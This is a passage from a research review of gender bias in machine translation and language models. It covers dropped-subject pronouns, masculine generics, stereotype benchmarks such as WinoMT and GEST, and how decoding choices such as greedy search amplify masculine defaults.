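The test accepts only "one" as correct, as in "One runs faster". The researchers rejected "they" because it can be plural, which matters in these sentences because "They run faster" would mean that both rivals do. GPT-4's 13% is therefore not necessarily a sign of careful neutrality.

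The smallest NLLB-200 model used "he" and "she" almost equally in sentences that left the gender open. This is hardly a success, because it chose the right pronoun only a quarter of the time when the context made the gender clear. A larger NLLB-200 model, with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote "he" in 67.5% of the open sentences and "she" in 27%.

The two best-known systems used "he" more often than "she" on both topics, though the size of the gap varied. In sentences about leadership, Google Translate used "he" 5.9 times as often as "she", and GPT-4 used it 4.3 times as often. In sentences about traits that people associate with women, the ratios were 2.8 and 1.5. In a separate group of 790 sentences meant to involve no stereotype, GPT-4 wrote "he" in 49.9% and "she" in 32.4%, so stereotypes alone can't explain its preference for "he".

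### Dropped subjects in Turkish

Turkish speakers often drop the subject pronoun. Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal (2024), in *Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation*, collected 1,734 such sentences from film subtitles. Each expressed anger, pride, fear, joy, sadness or shame, and about half of the people were women in the original scenes. They excluded sentences with jobs or stereotyped adjectives so that only the emotion could influence the choice of pronoun. They translated every sentence into English twice, first alone and then with surrounding text that showed the person's gender.

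| System | Sentence alone: avoided choosing a gender | With context: right pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 72.2% | 52.5% |
| Gemini | 28.2% | 95.1% |
| DeepL | 23.1% | 91.9% |
| ChatGPT | 3.4% | 98.0% |

A system counted as avoiding the choice if it wrote "he/she" or "he/she/it", or left the pronoun out. "It", "I" and "they" counted as errors, although many English writers would call "they" the best translation, so the first column may underrate a system that often used it. In the second column, leaving out the pronoun counted as right for both men and women, which makes the scores a little generous.

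When the systems chose between "he" and "she" for a sentence on its own, all four used "he" more often overall. Google Translate and Gemini did so for every emotion. ChatGPT wrote "he" almost every time for anger, pride and fear. It used "she" more for sadness, shame and joy, as DeepL did to a lesser extent. About half of the people in the scenes were women, so "he" was too common whether the standard is equal use of the two pronouns or the actual share of women.

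When the text gave no evidence of a person's gender, ChatGPT almost always guessed, while Google Translate usually avoided guessing. When the context did show the gender, ChatGPT followed it, but Google Translate kept writing "he" for women. Google Translate's F1 score for women, which combines how many of the women it recognised with how often its "she" was right, was only 0.144 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.669 for men. A system with a strong masculine default in ambiguous sentences may therefore still translate clear ones more accurately than a system that avoids guessing.

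An earlier study, *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023), looked at jobs and everyday actions in Bengali and five other languages, including Turkish. According to Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal's summary, ChatGPT treated doctors and people who went to work as men, and nurses and people who cooked as women.

### Newer tests, mostly into other languages

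The job tests from 2026 use target languages with grammatical gender. Albayrak's *WinoTR*, in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), covers translation from Turkish into German and Spanish. It has 4,752 sentences that each mention two jobs, such as one in which a developer argues with a designer. A third of the sentences have no gender cue. Another third have a cue that fits the stereotype of the job, as when the developer argues because "the man" disliked the design, and "the man" refers to the developer. In the last third, the cue contradicts the stereotype. Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o translated the sentences between May and July 2025.

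Without a gender cue, 62.9% of the translations matched the stereotype. Feminine forms made up 17.3%, but the paper's text and one of its tables differ on whether this covers all jobs or only those stereotyped as women's. If both kinds of job were equally common among the translations, the 17.3% would have to cover all jobs to be consistent with the 62.9%. Feminine forms would then account for about 30% of the translations for "women's" jobs and 4% for "men's" jobs. The masculine default would therefore have a stronger effect than the stereotype, and most of the exceptions would be in "women's" jobs.

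Albayrak also estimated how much the cues changed the translations, using double machine learning, a statistical method that is useful when groups differ in other ways that could distort the comparison. One model predicts how likely a translation is to match the stereotype under each kind of cue, given the job, its position in the sentence, the sentence's length, the system and the target language. A second model uses the same information to predict which cue a sentence has. The method averages the differences between the first model's predictions for each cue, then corrects for that model's errors, using weights from the second model.

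The groups barely differed here, because the same jobs appeared in all of them. The translations matched the stereotype 75.4% of the time when the cue fitted it, and still did 50.7% of the time when the cue went against it. This difference of 24.7 points is close to the method's estimate of 24.5, so Albayrak's simple percentages are enough to show the effect.

The second estimate is easier to misread because it averages two opposite effects. Sentences with a cue matched the stereotype 63% of the time, against 62.9% without one, and Albayrak concludes that the presence of a cue has virtually no effect. But half of those cues supported the stereotype and raised the figure by about 12 points, while the other half opposed it and lowered the figure by about 12. The result doesn't mean that the systems ignored the cues. Even a perfect translator would match the stereotype in 100% of the first group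 and 0% of the second, for an average of 50%, and could show no overall effect either.

Albayrak's software couldn't reliably determine the gender in about 43% of the translations. It recorded some unclear cases as masculine, which may make the masculine default look stronger than it is.

In the same proceedings, Xu, Mendes and Hsu tested Google Translate, DeepL and six large language models from Chinese into Portuguese. They used 45 jobs, split equally between mostly male, mixed and mostly female ones by US figures. When the Chinese gave no cue to gender, 77.8% to 93.3% of the translations were masculine. A program that followed the majority gender in each job would have used the masculine for 21 of the 45, or 47%.

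Translation from Basque shows a similar pattern. When Murillo and colleagues translated Basque job sentences into Spanish, the genders chosen by GPT-5 and two other models correlated moderately with the real share of women in each job (above 0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the models still favoured the masculine. Relative to the real workforce, the most consistent masculine bias was for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women in the Basque Country. Nurse was the only job that several models translated mostly as feminine.

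None of this can be converted directly into a rate of "he" in English. The English words "developer" and "designer" don't mark gender. A masculine noun in Spanish or Portuguese can also be a masculine generic, while few English readers now read "he" as generic.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the pronoun to which each of ten language models gave the highest probability for various jobs, without any context. The models were completing English text, not translating. For an accountant, eight models favoured "he", although 57.2% of US accountants are women. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters favoured "they", and an Olmo model with 7 billion favoured "she". The Olmo model also favoured "she" for an architect, a broker and a chef, but "he" for a carpenter. A masculine default is common among these models, but not universal.

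### What this means for Spanish, Catalan, Arabic and Slovak

None of these tests shows how often a current model writes "he" for a Spanish sentence like "Llegó tarde" (he or she arrived late). The tests in earlier sections don't either, because their Spanish sentences showed the person's gender or didn't need "he" or "she" in English.

The Turkish subtitles are the best substitute for Spanish and Catalan data, because they contain ordinary verbs with dropped subjects instead of lists of jobs. They suggest that a model with no other evidence will usually write "he", and that the emotion in the sentence can affect the choice. These tendencies matter less for Slovak and Arabic, whose verbs leave the gender open less often.

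The size of the effect could differ between Spanish and Turkish even for matching sentences, because a model has seen different texts in each language during training. Prates and colleagues found very different rates of "she" for Finnish and Turkish with almost identical sentences. Researchers could measure the effect directly by collecting Spanish sentences such as "Estaba un poco triste cuando llegó" from scenes with equal numbers of men and women. They would have to remove every gendered adjective, article and name nearby, and then translate each sentence several times. Translating the same sentences with their original context would show how often that context indicates the person's gender.

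## What in language and society favours the masculine and the stereotype?

Translation programs and language models learn to favour "he" from text that people wrote. Part of the cause is grammatical, because masculine generics make masculine forms common even where the writer has no particular man in mind. The rest is social, because some kinds of text, especially news, mention men more than women, and writers connect certain jobs and traits with one gender. It is doubtful whether grammatical gender also strengthens speakers' stereotypes.

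### How masculine generics skew the text

Suppose a set of Spanish texts mentions 25 particular men, 25 particular women, and 50 mixed groups or people of unknown gender. Writers who follow the traditional rule use a masculine form for everyone except the 25 women. Masculine forms then outnumber feminine ones by three to one, although the texts mention as many particular women as particular men. Translation carries some of this imbalance into English. If a human translator renders a general rule about "el médico" with "the doctor" and then "he", the translation gives any model trained on it an example of "he" used for a doctor of unknown gender.

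The FLORES test set isolates the effect of grammar, because every language version is a translation of the same English sentences. In *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) counted nouns such as "woman", "father" and "person" in 55 languages. Multiplying the percentages they published by the number of words in each version gives these counts.

| Version of FLORES | Masculine nouns | Feminine nouns |
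|---|---|---|
| English | 15 | 28 |
| Spanish | 54 | 28 |
| Catalan | 40 | 30 |
| Slovak | 11 | 23 |
| Arabic | 12 | 13 |

The English and Spanish versions have the same number of feminine nouns, but the Spanish one has more than three times as many masculine nouns. Much of the difference probably comes from words like "padres", which count as masculine even when they mean "parents". Slovak has a separate word for parents, "rodičia", which may be why its balance of masculine and feminine nouns is similar to that of English. The Arabic counts are low, probably because the method matches whole words and Arabic attaches articles and possessives to the noun.

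The counts are small and the word lists leave out pronouns and job titles, so a language could look balanced here and still favour the masculine elsewhere. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) describes standard Polish, a close relative of Slovak, as strongly dominated by masculine forms.

Translators add some masculine nouns themselves. In one English sentence from a set of news sentences that Muller and colleagues also examined, a shark injures a "13-year-old". The child is "un niño" in the Spanish translation and "un nen" in the Catalan, both meaning "a boy". The translators may have known the child's sex from the rest of the story, but the English sentence doesn't show it.

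### Do readers take the masculine to mean men?

The Real Academia Española and many linguists regard a masculine form like "los pasajeros" as simply unmarked, meaning that speakers use it when a distinction doesn't matter. English speakers likewise use "lion" for either sex but "lioness" only for a female.

In *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, the psychologists Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008) gave readers a sentence about a group, such as spies or beauticians, followed by one that mentioned "one of the women" or "one of the men". The readers judged whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation. English readers relied on stereotypes about the role. French and German readers, who saw masculine plurals, took longer to accept women, even in groups of beauticians, as the British magazine The Psychologist reports.

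In later experiments, researchers found the same tendency and tried to change it. Gygax, Sato and colleagues (2020) review several of them in *The masculine form in grammatically gendered languages and its multiple interpretations*. In these, French speakers decided whether a relative, such as a sister or brother, could belong to a group like "musiciens" (musicians).

| Test | Said a female relative could belong | Said a male relative could belong |
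|---|---|---|
| Masculine group names only | 59% | 95% |
| Feminine group names also in the test | 48% | 95% |
| Another experiment, before a reminder that the masculine can be generic | 58% | 95% |
| The same experiment, after the reminder | 95% | 98% |

The reminder nearly closed the gap in the answers, but people still took longer to say yes to a sister than to a brother. Practice worked better than instruction. In a different experiment, which included more female relatives than male ones, participants became more willing to accept the women and accepted them faster.

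Gygax and colleagues suggest that the male meaning comes to mind first because it is more frequent and children learn it first, by about age six. In a German experiment they review, readers objected less to "Der Lehrer ist meine Schwester" (the teacher, masculine, is my sister) than to "Die Lehrerin ist mein Bruder" (the teacher, feminine, is my brother), which fits the grammarians' account.

These results show that a form can include women by rule and still make readers think of men first. They don't refute the claim that the masculine is unmarked, since most participants accepted women in a masculine group, and nearly all did so once reminded of the rule. But the experiments mostly used French and German, not the four languages discussed here. Many of them also presented nouns with little or no context and asked directly about men and women, whereas a reader of a real article usually has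 more context.

The finding matters for translation because a human translator who pictures a man when reading "un médico" is likely to write "he". That "he" may then end up in the data from which a translation program learns.

### Masculine generics in the answers of language models

Language models also produce masculine generics about as readily as people do. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) asked six models everyday questions in French that concerned nobody in particular. Among answers to questions without a masculine generic, 27.57% contained at least one, compared with 78.55% of answers to questions that included one.

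The first figure understates how common masculine generics are, because many answers don't mention people. Among those that do, about 69% to 76% include a masculine generic, which implies that only around four answers in ten mention anyone. The models seldom used forms that name both genders, such as "vendeur(euse)" for a seller. Neutral nouns, mainly "personne" (person), were more common.

Doyen and Todirascu also examined two collections of answers written by people. When the question contained no masculine generic, masculine generics made up 54% to 59% of the nouns for people in the models' answers, compared with 61% and 65% in the human answers. One human collection had a smaller share of answers with masculine generics than any model did, but this difference disappeared when only answers that mentioned people were counted. The models therefore seem to reproduce ordinary French usage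 without exaggerating it.

The study counts every masculine generic as biased, so someone who accepts the Real Academia Española's view could read its results as a measure of normal grammar. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write differently. If they don't, chatbots are adding more masculine generics to the text that later models train on.

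### Who gets written about

English text shows the social part of the imbalance more clearly, because English has few masculine generics. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, compared the English and Spanish sides of four collections of translated text that researchers often use to train translation programs. They took two samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each collection. In English they counted words such as "he", "her", "man" and "girls". In Spanish they had GPT-4 Turbo find the nouns and pronouns that referred to people and label their grammatical gender.

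The ratios below combine the two samples. The last column is a rough estimate of how common masculine generics would have to be to explain the whole difference between the languages.

| Collection | Masculine to feminine, English | Masculine to feminine, Spanish | Masculine generics needed, as a share of Spanish words for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl (European Parliament debates) | 1.4 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 51% |
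| CCAligned (web pages) | 1.1 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 | 61% |
| Global Voices (international news and stories) | 1.4 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 55% |
| WMT-News (news) | 3.3 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 35% |

In Europarl, feminine words make up 41% of the gendered words in English but only 20% of the words for people in Spanish. If masculine generics caused the whole difference, about half of the Spanish words (1 − 20/41) would have to be masculine generics.

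That estimate may be too high, because the two methods count different things. A Spanish article about a particular male minister adds "ministro" to the masculine total, while "minister" adds nothing in English. The English numbers are also small, with only 60 gendered words in the two CCAligned samples together. Nouns that are always feminine, such as "persona", lower the estimate.

The English news samples stand out, with masculine words outnumbering feminine ones by more than three to one. Masculine generics can hardly explain that, so most of the imbalance must come from whom the news is about. Europarl has the lowest ratio in Spanish, which Derner and colleagues connect with the European Parliament's commitment to gender equality. The English figures don't support that explanation, because Europarl's ratio is the same as Global Voices' and higher than the web pages'.

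English text outside the news can be close to gender-balanced. In a large sample of raw web pages, Muller and colleagues found that 0.120% of the English words were feminine nouns from their list and 0.115% were masculine. Spanish and Catalan leaned towards the masculine in all three collections they examined.

Even neutral English words lean somewhat masculine in use. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) used a language model to estimate which gender fitted words such as "person" and "people" in two collections of English novels, one of them science fiction. In most sentences the word stayed neutral. When it didn't, the model classified it as masculine about twice as often as feminine (11.4% against 5.1% in the science fiction, and 14.9% against 7.5% in the other collection). In the science fiction, the masculine cases tended to appear in sentences about invention, technical work and physical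 action in groups.

### Traits as well as jobs

Stereotypes also concern character and appearance, but most translation tests use lists of jobs and so leave these out. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) presents GEST, a test built around 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men. Five professional translators wrote most of its 3,565 sentences with Slovak in mind. Each sentence is gender-neutral in English but shows the speaker's gender in Slovak. For example, "I am emotional" becomes "Som emotívny" for a man and "Som emotívna" for a woman.

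Four translation systems, including Google Translate and DeepL, translated the sentences from English into Slovak and eight other Slavic languages. On average, they used the masculine for 86% of the sentences that fit a stereotype about men and for 70% of those that fit one about women. Two simple formulas separate the masculine default from stereotyped choices:

masculine rate = (0.86 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.78

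stereotype rate = 0.86 − 0.70 = 0.16

A system that always used the masculine would have a masculine rate of 1 and a stereotype rate of 0, while one that always followed the stereotype would have a masculine rate of 0.5 and a stereotype rate of 1. The real systems were much closer to the first, since even sentences that sounded stereotypically female usually came out as masculine. Sentences about beauty came out as feminine most often in 31 of the 32 combinations of system and language, while those about leadership and professionalism were the most masculine.

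The topic of a sentence can matter as much as its meaning. Sentences that fit a stereotype about men but contained a word such as "children" or "partner" came out as masculine only 78% of the time. Sentences for the stereotype "men are sexual" even leaned towards the feminine, which Pikuliak and colleagues suggest reflects how often people sexualise women in text.

In a second part of the study, the researchers put each English sentence in quotation marks and compared the probabilities of "he said" and "she said" in 33 language models. All of them leaned more towards "he" for stereotypes about men than for stereotypes about women. A translator faces the same choice with the Spanish «Soy fuerte», dijo ("I'm strong," he or she said), because neither "fuerte" nor "dijo" shows the speaker's gender.

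Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, extended the test to 30 European languages, including Spanish, Catalan and Slovak but not Arabic. They translated the GEST sentences with Google Translate. Professional translators checked a sample and agreed with the automatic gender labels in 95.9% of cases. For each sentence, the researchers measured how probable the masculine version was relative to the feminine one. They then divided the average for stereotypes about men by the average for stereotypes about women. A score above 1 means the model follows the stereotypes.

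The 24 models in the study all scored above 1 on average. The strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Larger models followed these stereotypes more closely, and further training to follow instructions didn't reliably reduce this. Rowe and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are complex patterns in text, which a more capable model learns better. They tested only models with public weights, and none from 2026.

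The same stereotypes appeared in Finnish and Turkish, which have no grammatical gender, as in Spanish and Slovak, which do. This suggests that a model can learn them without grammatical gender. But all the sentences come from one English list, so the test can't detect a stereotype that exists only in Catalonia, for example. Models also learn from many languages at once, so a stereotype in a model's Finnish may come from English text.

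A word's part of speech may itself favour the masculine. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) found that 12 models associate verbs and adverbs with men more strongly than they do nouns, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and connects this with the stereotype that men act. If the pattern carries over to translation, a Spanish sentence that is little more than a verb, such as "Llegó" ("he or she arrived"), could be more likely to be translated with "he", whatever action it describes, but this would need to be tested separately.

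### Does grammatical gender make people think in stereotypes?

Speakers of Spanish have to mark gender far more often than speakers of Finnish. Gabriel and Gygax (2017), in *Gender and Linguistic Sexism*, argue that this makes gender more noticeable as a social category, even when it is irrelevant. If they are right, speakers of languages with grammatical gender should hold stronger gender stereotypes.

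Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared implicit association test results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries. The test measures how much faster people sort words when "male" shares a key with "career" and "female" with "family" than when the pairs are swapped. The researchers grouped the countries by main language, which gave 25 languages, and found no reliable difference in scores between the 12 with grammatical gender and the 13 without it.

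Speakers of languages with more separate job terms for men and women, like "waiter" and "waitress", associated men with careers more strongly. The correlation was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. A language can have grammatical gender without having many such pairs. French, for example, uses one form for many jobs, such as "athlète" and "juge" (judge).

Lewis and Lupyan also measured stereotypes in the languages themselves, using software that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. In its simplest form, a word's gender score is:

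average cosine with words like "she" and "woman" − average cosine with words like "he" and "man"

Scores calculated from film and television subtitles for 4,671 English words had a correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings of how feminine or masculine the words were. A similar calculation for each language compared how closely its words for men and women were linked to careers and families. In languages whose text linked men more strongly with careers, speakers tended to make that link more strongly too, with a correlation of 0.48 for Wikipedia text and 0.50 for subtitles.

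The study can't show whether language shapes people's associations or only reflects them. Twenty-five languages are a small sample, and several are closely related. The median age of a country's population predicted the associations about as well as job titles did (0.61). People took the test in English, and their stated views on men, women and careers had no clear connection with their language's job titles. The 25 languages included Spanish and Arabic but not Catalan or Slovak.

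However, *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders* (Young, 2020) describes an analysis of millions of pages in 45 languages, which concluded that gendered languages shape prejudice against women. The analysis examined text, so it is weaker evidence of what speakers believe than a test of the speakers would be. It could still matter for translation programs, which learn from text.

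Some researchers claim that grammatical gender affects how people see objects. In 2003 Lera Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips reported an experiment in which German and Spanish speakers described objects in English. The word for "key" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. The German speakers called keys "hard" and "heavy", while the Spanish speakers called them "golden" and "lovely".

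The experiment became famous, but Anne Mickan, Maren Schiefke and Anatol Stefanowitsch failed to replicate it in 2014. A 2019 review by Steven Samuel, Geoff Cole and Madeline Eacott found that support for such effects depended heavily on the task and that the results often had other explanations. For example, if a test asks whether a key should have a man's or a woman's voice, a Spanish speaker may use the grammar because the question has no obvious answer. Gygax and colleagues nevertheless cite Boroditsky's work as evidence that grammatical gender influences how people picture things.

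Better evidence shows that grammar affects how readers understand nouns for people. In one experiment in the same review, French-English bilinguals judged sentences about groups such as dieticians. They relied on the job's stereotype when reading in English, but more readily accepted men as members of the group when reading the masculine plural in French. The change was larger in those who spoke their second language better. Since the readers and their beliefs were the same, the difference must come from the language they were reading.

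## How does a model turn a tendency in text into a choice?

A translation model gives both "he" and "she" a probability, but its translation can usually contain only one of them. A model that always outputs the most likely word can therefore turn a moderate majority of "he" in the training text into "he" every time. This can cause errors even when the source shows that the person is a woman, because a feminine ending may raise the probability of "she" but still leave it below that of "he". Other steps in building and running a translation program can add to the imbalance, but researchers have rarely tested their effects directly in translation into English.

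### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of the training sentences about engineers continue with "he" and 30% with "she", and that a model has learned these proportions exactly. When the source doesn't show an engineer's gender, the model gives "he" a probability of 0.7. Greedy decoding then writes "he" for every such engineer, so 70% in the training text becomes 100% in the translations.

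Developers have a reason to accept this. If 70% of the reference translations also have "he", always writing "he" matches 70% of them, while randomly writing "he" 70% of the time would match 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Programs that sample their words can produce the same imbalance in a milder form. Many have a setting called temperature (T), which makes likely words even likelier when it is below 1. With only two options, the formula is:

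new P("he") = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

| Temperature | Share of "he" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 97% |
| close to 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% |

Now suppose that the source does contain a clue. For some other job, the odds before the clue are 9 to 1 in favour of "he". The clue is a feminine ending that is five times likelier when the person is a woman than when the person is a man. Multiplying the odds by the strength of the clue gives:

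9/1 × 1/5 = 9/5

"He" is still ahead by 9 to 5, a probability of 64%, and greedy decoding writes "he" for a woman.

The link a model can learn between a Spanish feminine ending and "she" is weaker than one might expect. Feminine endings also agree with "persona" and with the words for objects such as tables. Some translations in the training data are wrong, and the model may not have connected the ending with the right person.

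| Odds of "he" to "she" before any clue | Clue in the source | Odds afterwards | Likeliest pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | none | 9 to 1 | "he", a guess |
| 9 to 1 | one feminine clue | 9 to 5 | "he", an error |
| 9 to 1 | two independent feminine clues | 9 to 25 | "she", correct |
| 1 to 4 | none | 1 to 4 | "she", a guess |
| 1 to 4 | one masculine clue | 5 to 4 | "he", correct |

The last two rows could describe a job such as nursing. The masculine clue is no stronger than the feminine one, but the starting odds against it are smaller. A neural network doesn't do this calculation explicitly, and real clues are seldom independent. Still, the example shows that guesses and errors can have the same cause, and that a model can improve by starting from more even odds or by using the clues better.

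The next table lists the steps where a program can add to the imbalance and the kind of translation in which researchers have tested each step.

| Step | Possible effect | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the likeliest output | a common pronoun becomes even more common | translation into English |
| Splitting words into pieces | feminine forms have more pieces | translation out of English only |
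| Training on isolated sentences | the model learns how often "she" occurs, but not when | translation into English, indirectly |
| Translating through a third language | the source's gender is lost on the way | French and Italian |
| Matching sentences to build training data | masculine versions look like closer matches | similarity to English sentences, not translation |
| Selecting translations by an automatic score | feminine versions lose to masculine ones | translation into languages with grammatical gender only |

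### Searching for the likeliest output

The best evidence about search comes from translation into English. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compares beam search with sampling in a model trained on German and English text. Where the human translation had "she", the model also used "she" 35% of the time with sampling but 4% with beam search. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search sometimes replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones, but never the reverse.

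That difference can't be attributed entirely to the search method. Beam search usually produces better translations, so the researchers stopped training the beam search model early to match the two methods in overall quality (a BLEU score of 16.2). That model had seen only a third of the training data, once, while the sampling model was fully trained. A barely trained model may well rely more on common words, whatever the decoding method.

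A second comparison avoids this problem by using fully trained models. When the researchers lowered the temperature or switched to beam search, the share of masculine pronouns rose in English translations from both German and French. In translations from English into German, the share of feminine pronouns rose instead. The German word "sie" is more common than "er" (he) because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". Both changes therefore increase the share of the more common word, which in English is "he".

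These were small models of a type that is now obsolete. If a current model gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.99, choosing the most likely word does no harm. Search should matter most where the probabilities are closer, as in late binding or when the source doesn't specify gender. Sampling isn't an obvious improvement, since it lowered the fully trained German–English model's score by 14 BLEU points.

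Search can also discard a correct translation that the model can produce. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, made beam search keep candidates with different genders, then ranked them by how well they fitted the gender clues in the source. Accuracy rose strongly in three language pairs without retraining. All three pairs had English as the source, so the result doesn't show how often search discards the right English pronoun.

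### Word pieces

Models usually have a single piece for a common word, but split rarer words into several. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) counted the pieces in human translations of English job titles. Feminine forms tended to have more pieces than masculine ones, and only a few feminine forms were a single piece. Forms that went against a job's stereotype also had more pieces than forms that fitted it, but the difference was smaller. Both kinds probably have more pieces because they are rarer in the training text.

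The difference between masculine and feminine was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine form often changes only the last letter, as in "consejero" and "consejera" (adviser). Slovak more often adds an ending, as in "lekár" and "lekárka" (doctor), so the difference may be larger there.

Splitting a word into more pieces doesn't by itself make it less likely. The model multiplies the probabilities of the pieces, and if the first piece makes the rest nearly certain, the later pieces barely lower the product. Splitting is also less of a concern for the output when translating into English, because "he" and "she" are both short and very common. Any effect would have to come from the source text, if a model understands "lekárka" in two or three pieces less well than "lekár" in one. The piece counts don't test whether it does.

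### Training on isolated sentences

Many translation models learned from sentence pairs taken out of their documents. If one pair is "Llegó tarde" and "She arrived late", nothing in the Spanish shows that the subject is female. The model can learn from such pairs how often each pronoun is used to translate "llegó", but not how to tell which one is right. When it next has to choose a pronoun for "llegó", it has only those proportions to go by.

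Google's comparison on Wikipedia biographies, described earlier, supports this explanation, because the models that could use the surrounding text made far fewer gender errors. But *Gender Lost In Translation* (Cabrera and Niehues, 2023) cites a 2020 experiment by Christine Basta and colleagues in which joining each sentence to the one before it improved the translation of gender only slightly. One extra sentence may not contain the clue, and a model still has to learn to use it.

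### Translating through a third language

When developers have little translated text for a pair of languages, their program may translate through a third language, usually English. The Spanish "Me sentí alienada", said by a woman, becomes "I felt alienated", which doesn't show the speaker's gender. To translate that English into Slovak or French, the program has to choose a masculine or feminine form without that information.

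Cabrera and Niehues measured this loss between French and Italian, using 278 sentences from TED talks. They translated each sentence by way of English, German or Spanish. The table shows how often the program produced the right gendered word when speakers talked about themselves. The figures are low partly because a synonym of the expected word counted as a miss.

| Intermediate language | Women speaking | Men speaking |
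|---|---|---|
| English | 19.2% | 48.7% |
| German | 18.4% | 49.8% |
| Spanish | 29.4% | 45.7% |

Spanish preserved more of the women's forms, but German, despite its three grammatical genders, did no better than English. German adjectives have no gender ending after a verb such as "to be" or "to feel", so they lose the same information as English ones. Even with Spanish as the intermediate language, men's forms came out right much more often than women's, so the intermediate language can't be the only cause of the gap.

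English can have this effect even when the model never writes out an English version. A model trained only on language pairs that included English could also translate directly between French and Italian. When it did so, it got 20.2% of the women's words right, hardly more than when it went through English.

A program translating into English doesn't need English as an intermediate step. It could translate Catalan into English through Spanish, but this should do little harm because Catalan and Spanish mark gender in mostly the same places. The loss of gender information is a bigger problem for someone who translates a Spanish text into English and then translates the English version into Slovak.

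### Matching sentences for training data

Developers also build training data by searching the web for sentences that appear to be translations of each other. The search uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that, in most languages, encoders place masculine translations closer to the English sentence than feminine ones. It is unknown whether this leads developers to collect fewer feminine sentences.

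### Telling a masculine default from a stereotype

If a program translates a female mechanic as a man, it may have used its masculine default or followed a stereotype about mechanics. A single sentence can't show which, so researchers test programs on sentences about both men and women in stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. The next table shows the accuracy of three imaginary programs.

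| Program | Man in a "man's" job | Woman in a "man's" job | Man in a "woman's" job | Woman in a "woman's" job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always follows the stereotype | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always follows the source | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) presented WinoMT, the best-known test of this kind. Each of its 3,888 English sentences mentions two people by their roles and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" means the doctor. A correct Spanish translation needs "la doctora", but a biased program may write "el doctor" and "la enfermera". Masculine and feminine pronouns are about equally common, and half of the pronouns go against the job's gender stereotype, as determined from US employment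 figures.

A script matches the English role to its translation and identifies the gender. Native speakers agreed with the script on 87% of a sample and with each other on 90%.

Two differences in F1, the combined score described earlier, then summarise the errors. The gender gap is the score for men minus the score for women. The stereotype gap is the score for people in stereotypical roles minus the score for people in the other roles. With F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, a program that always used the masculine would have a gender gap of about 67 and a stereotype gap of 0.

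| System, 2019 | Spanish: gender gap | Spanish: stereotype gap | Arabic: gender gap | Arabic: stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 23.4 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 16.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 36.8 | 23.2 | 48.3 | 13.4 |
| Amazon Translate | 15.4 | 22.3 | 38.5 | 19.0 |
| SYSTRAN | 46.3 | 15.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |

SYSTRAN's stereotype gap of 5.3 in Arabic is the lowest in the table, but this is hardly a success, because the system used the masculine so often that stereotypes could have little effect. The two gaps therefore need to be read together.

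Stanovsky and colleagues also added "pretty" before the women's roles and "handsome" before the men's, and Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. In one sentence about a baker, it had combined "el panadero" (masculine) with "ella" (she). With "pretty" added, it wrote "la panadera bonita". As the worked example predicts, a second clue changed the choice when the first was too weak alone. The result also shows that the system relied on a stereotype, "pretty", even though the pronoun had already settled the baker's gender.

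WinoMT covers only translation out of English. In a Spanish source, "la doctora" would already mark the doctor as female, and a program translating it into English would have to choose a pronoun to match. The 2019 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the test.

### Does the model use the clue?

A model that always translates "librarian" as "la bibliotecaria" will be right whenever the librarian is a woman, even if it ignores the pronoun. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested models on pairs of WinoMT sentences that differed only in "he" or "she". A pair counted as correct only if both translations had the right gender. Flipping a coin for each sentence would get 25% of the pairs right.

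Their study covered three older translation models, and *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* later applied the method to three language models. Both studies used only English to Italian. The results also allow a comparison of the two gaps. These gaps are calculated here from simple accuracy, so they aren't on the same scale as the 2019 figures.

| Model | Both versions right | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
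|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 6.1% | 47 | 22 |
| NLLB-200 (600 million parameters) | 30.2% | 36 | 28 |
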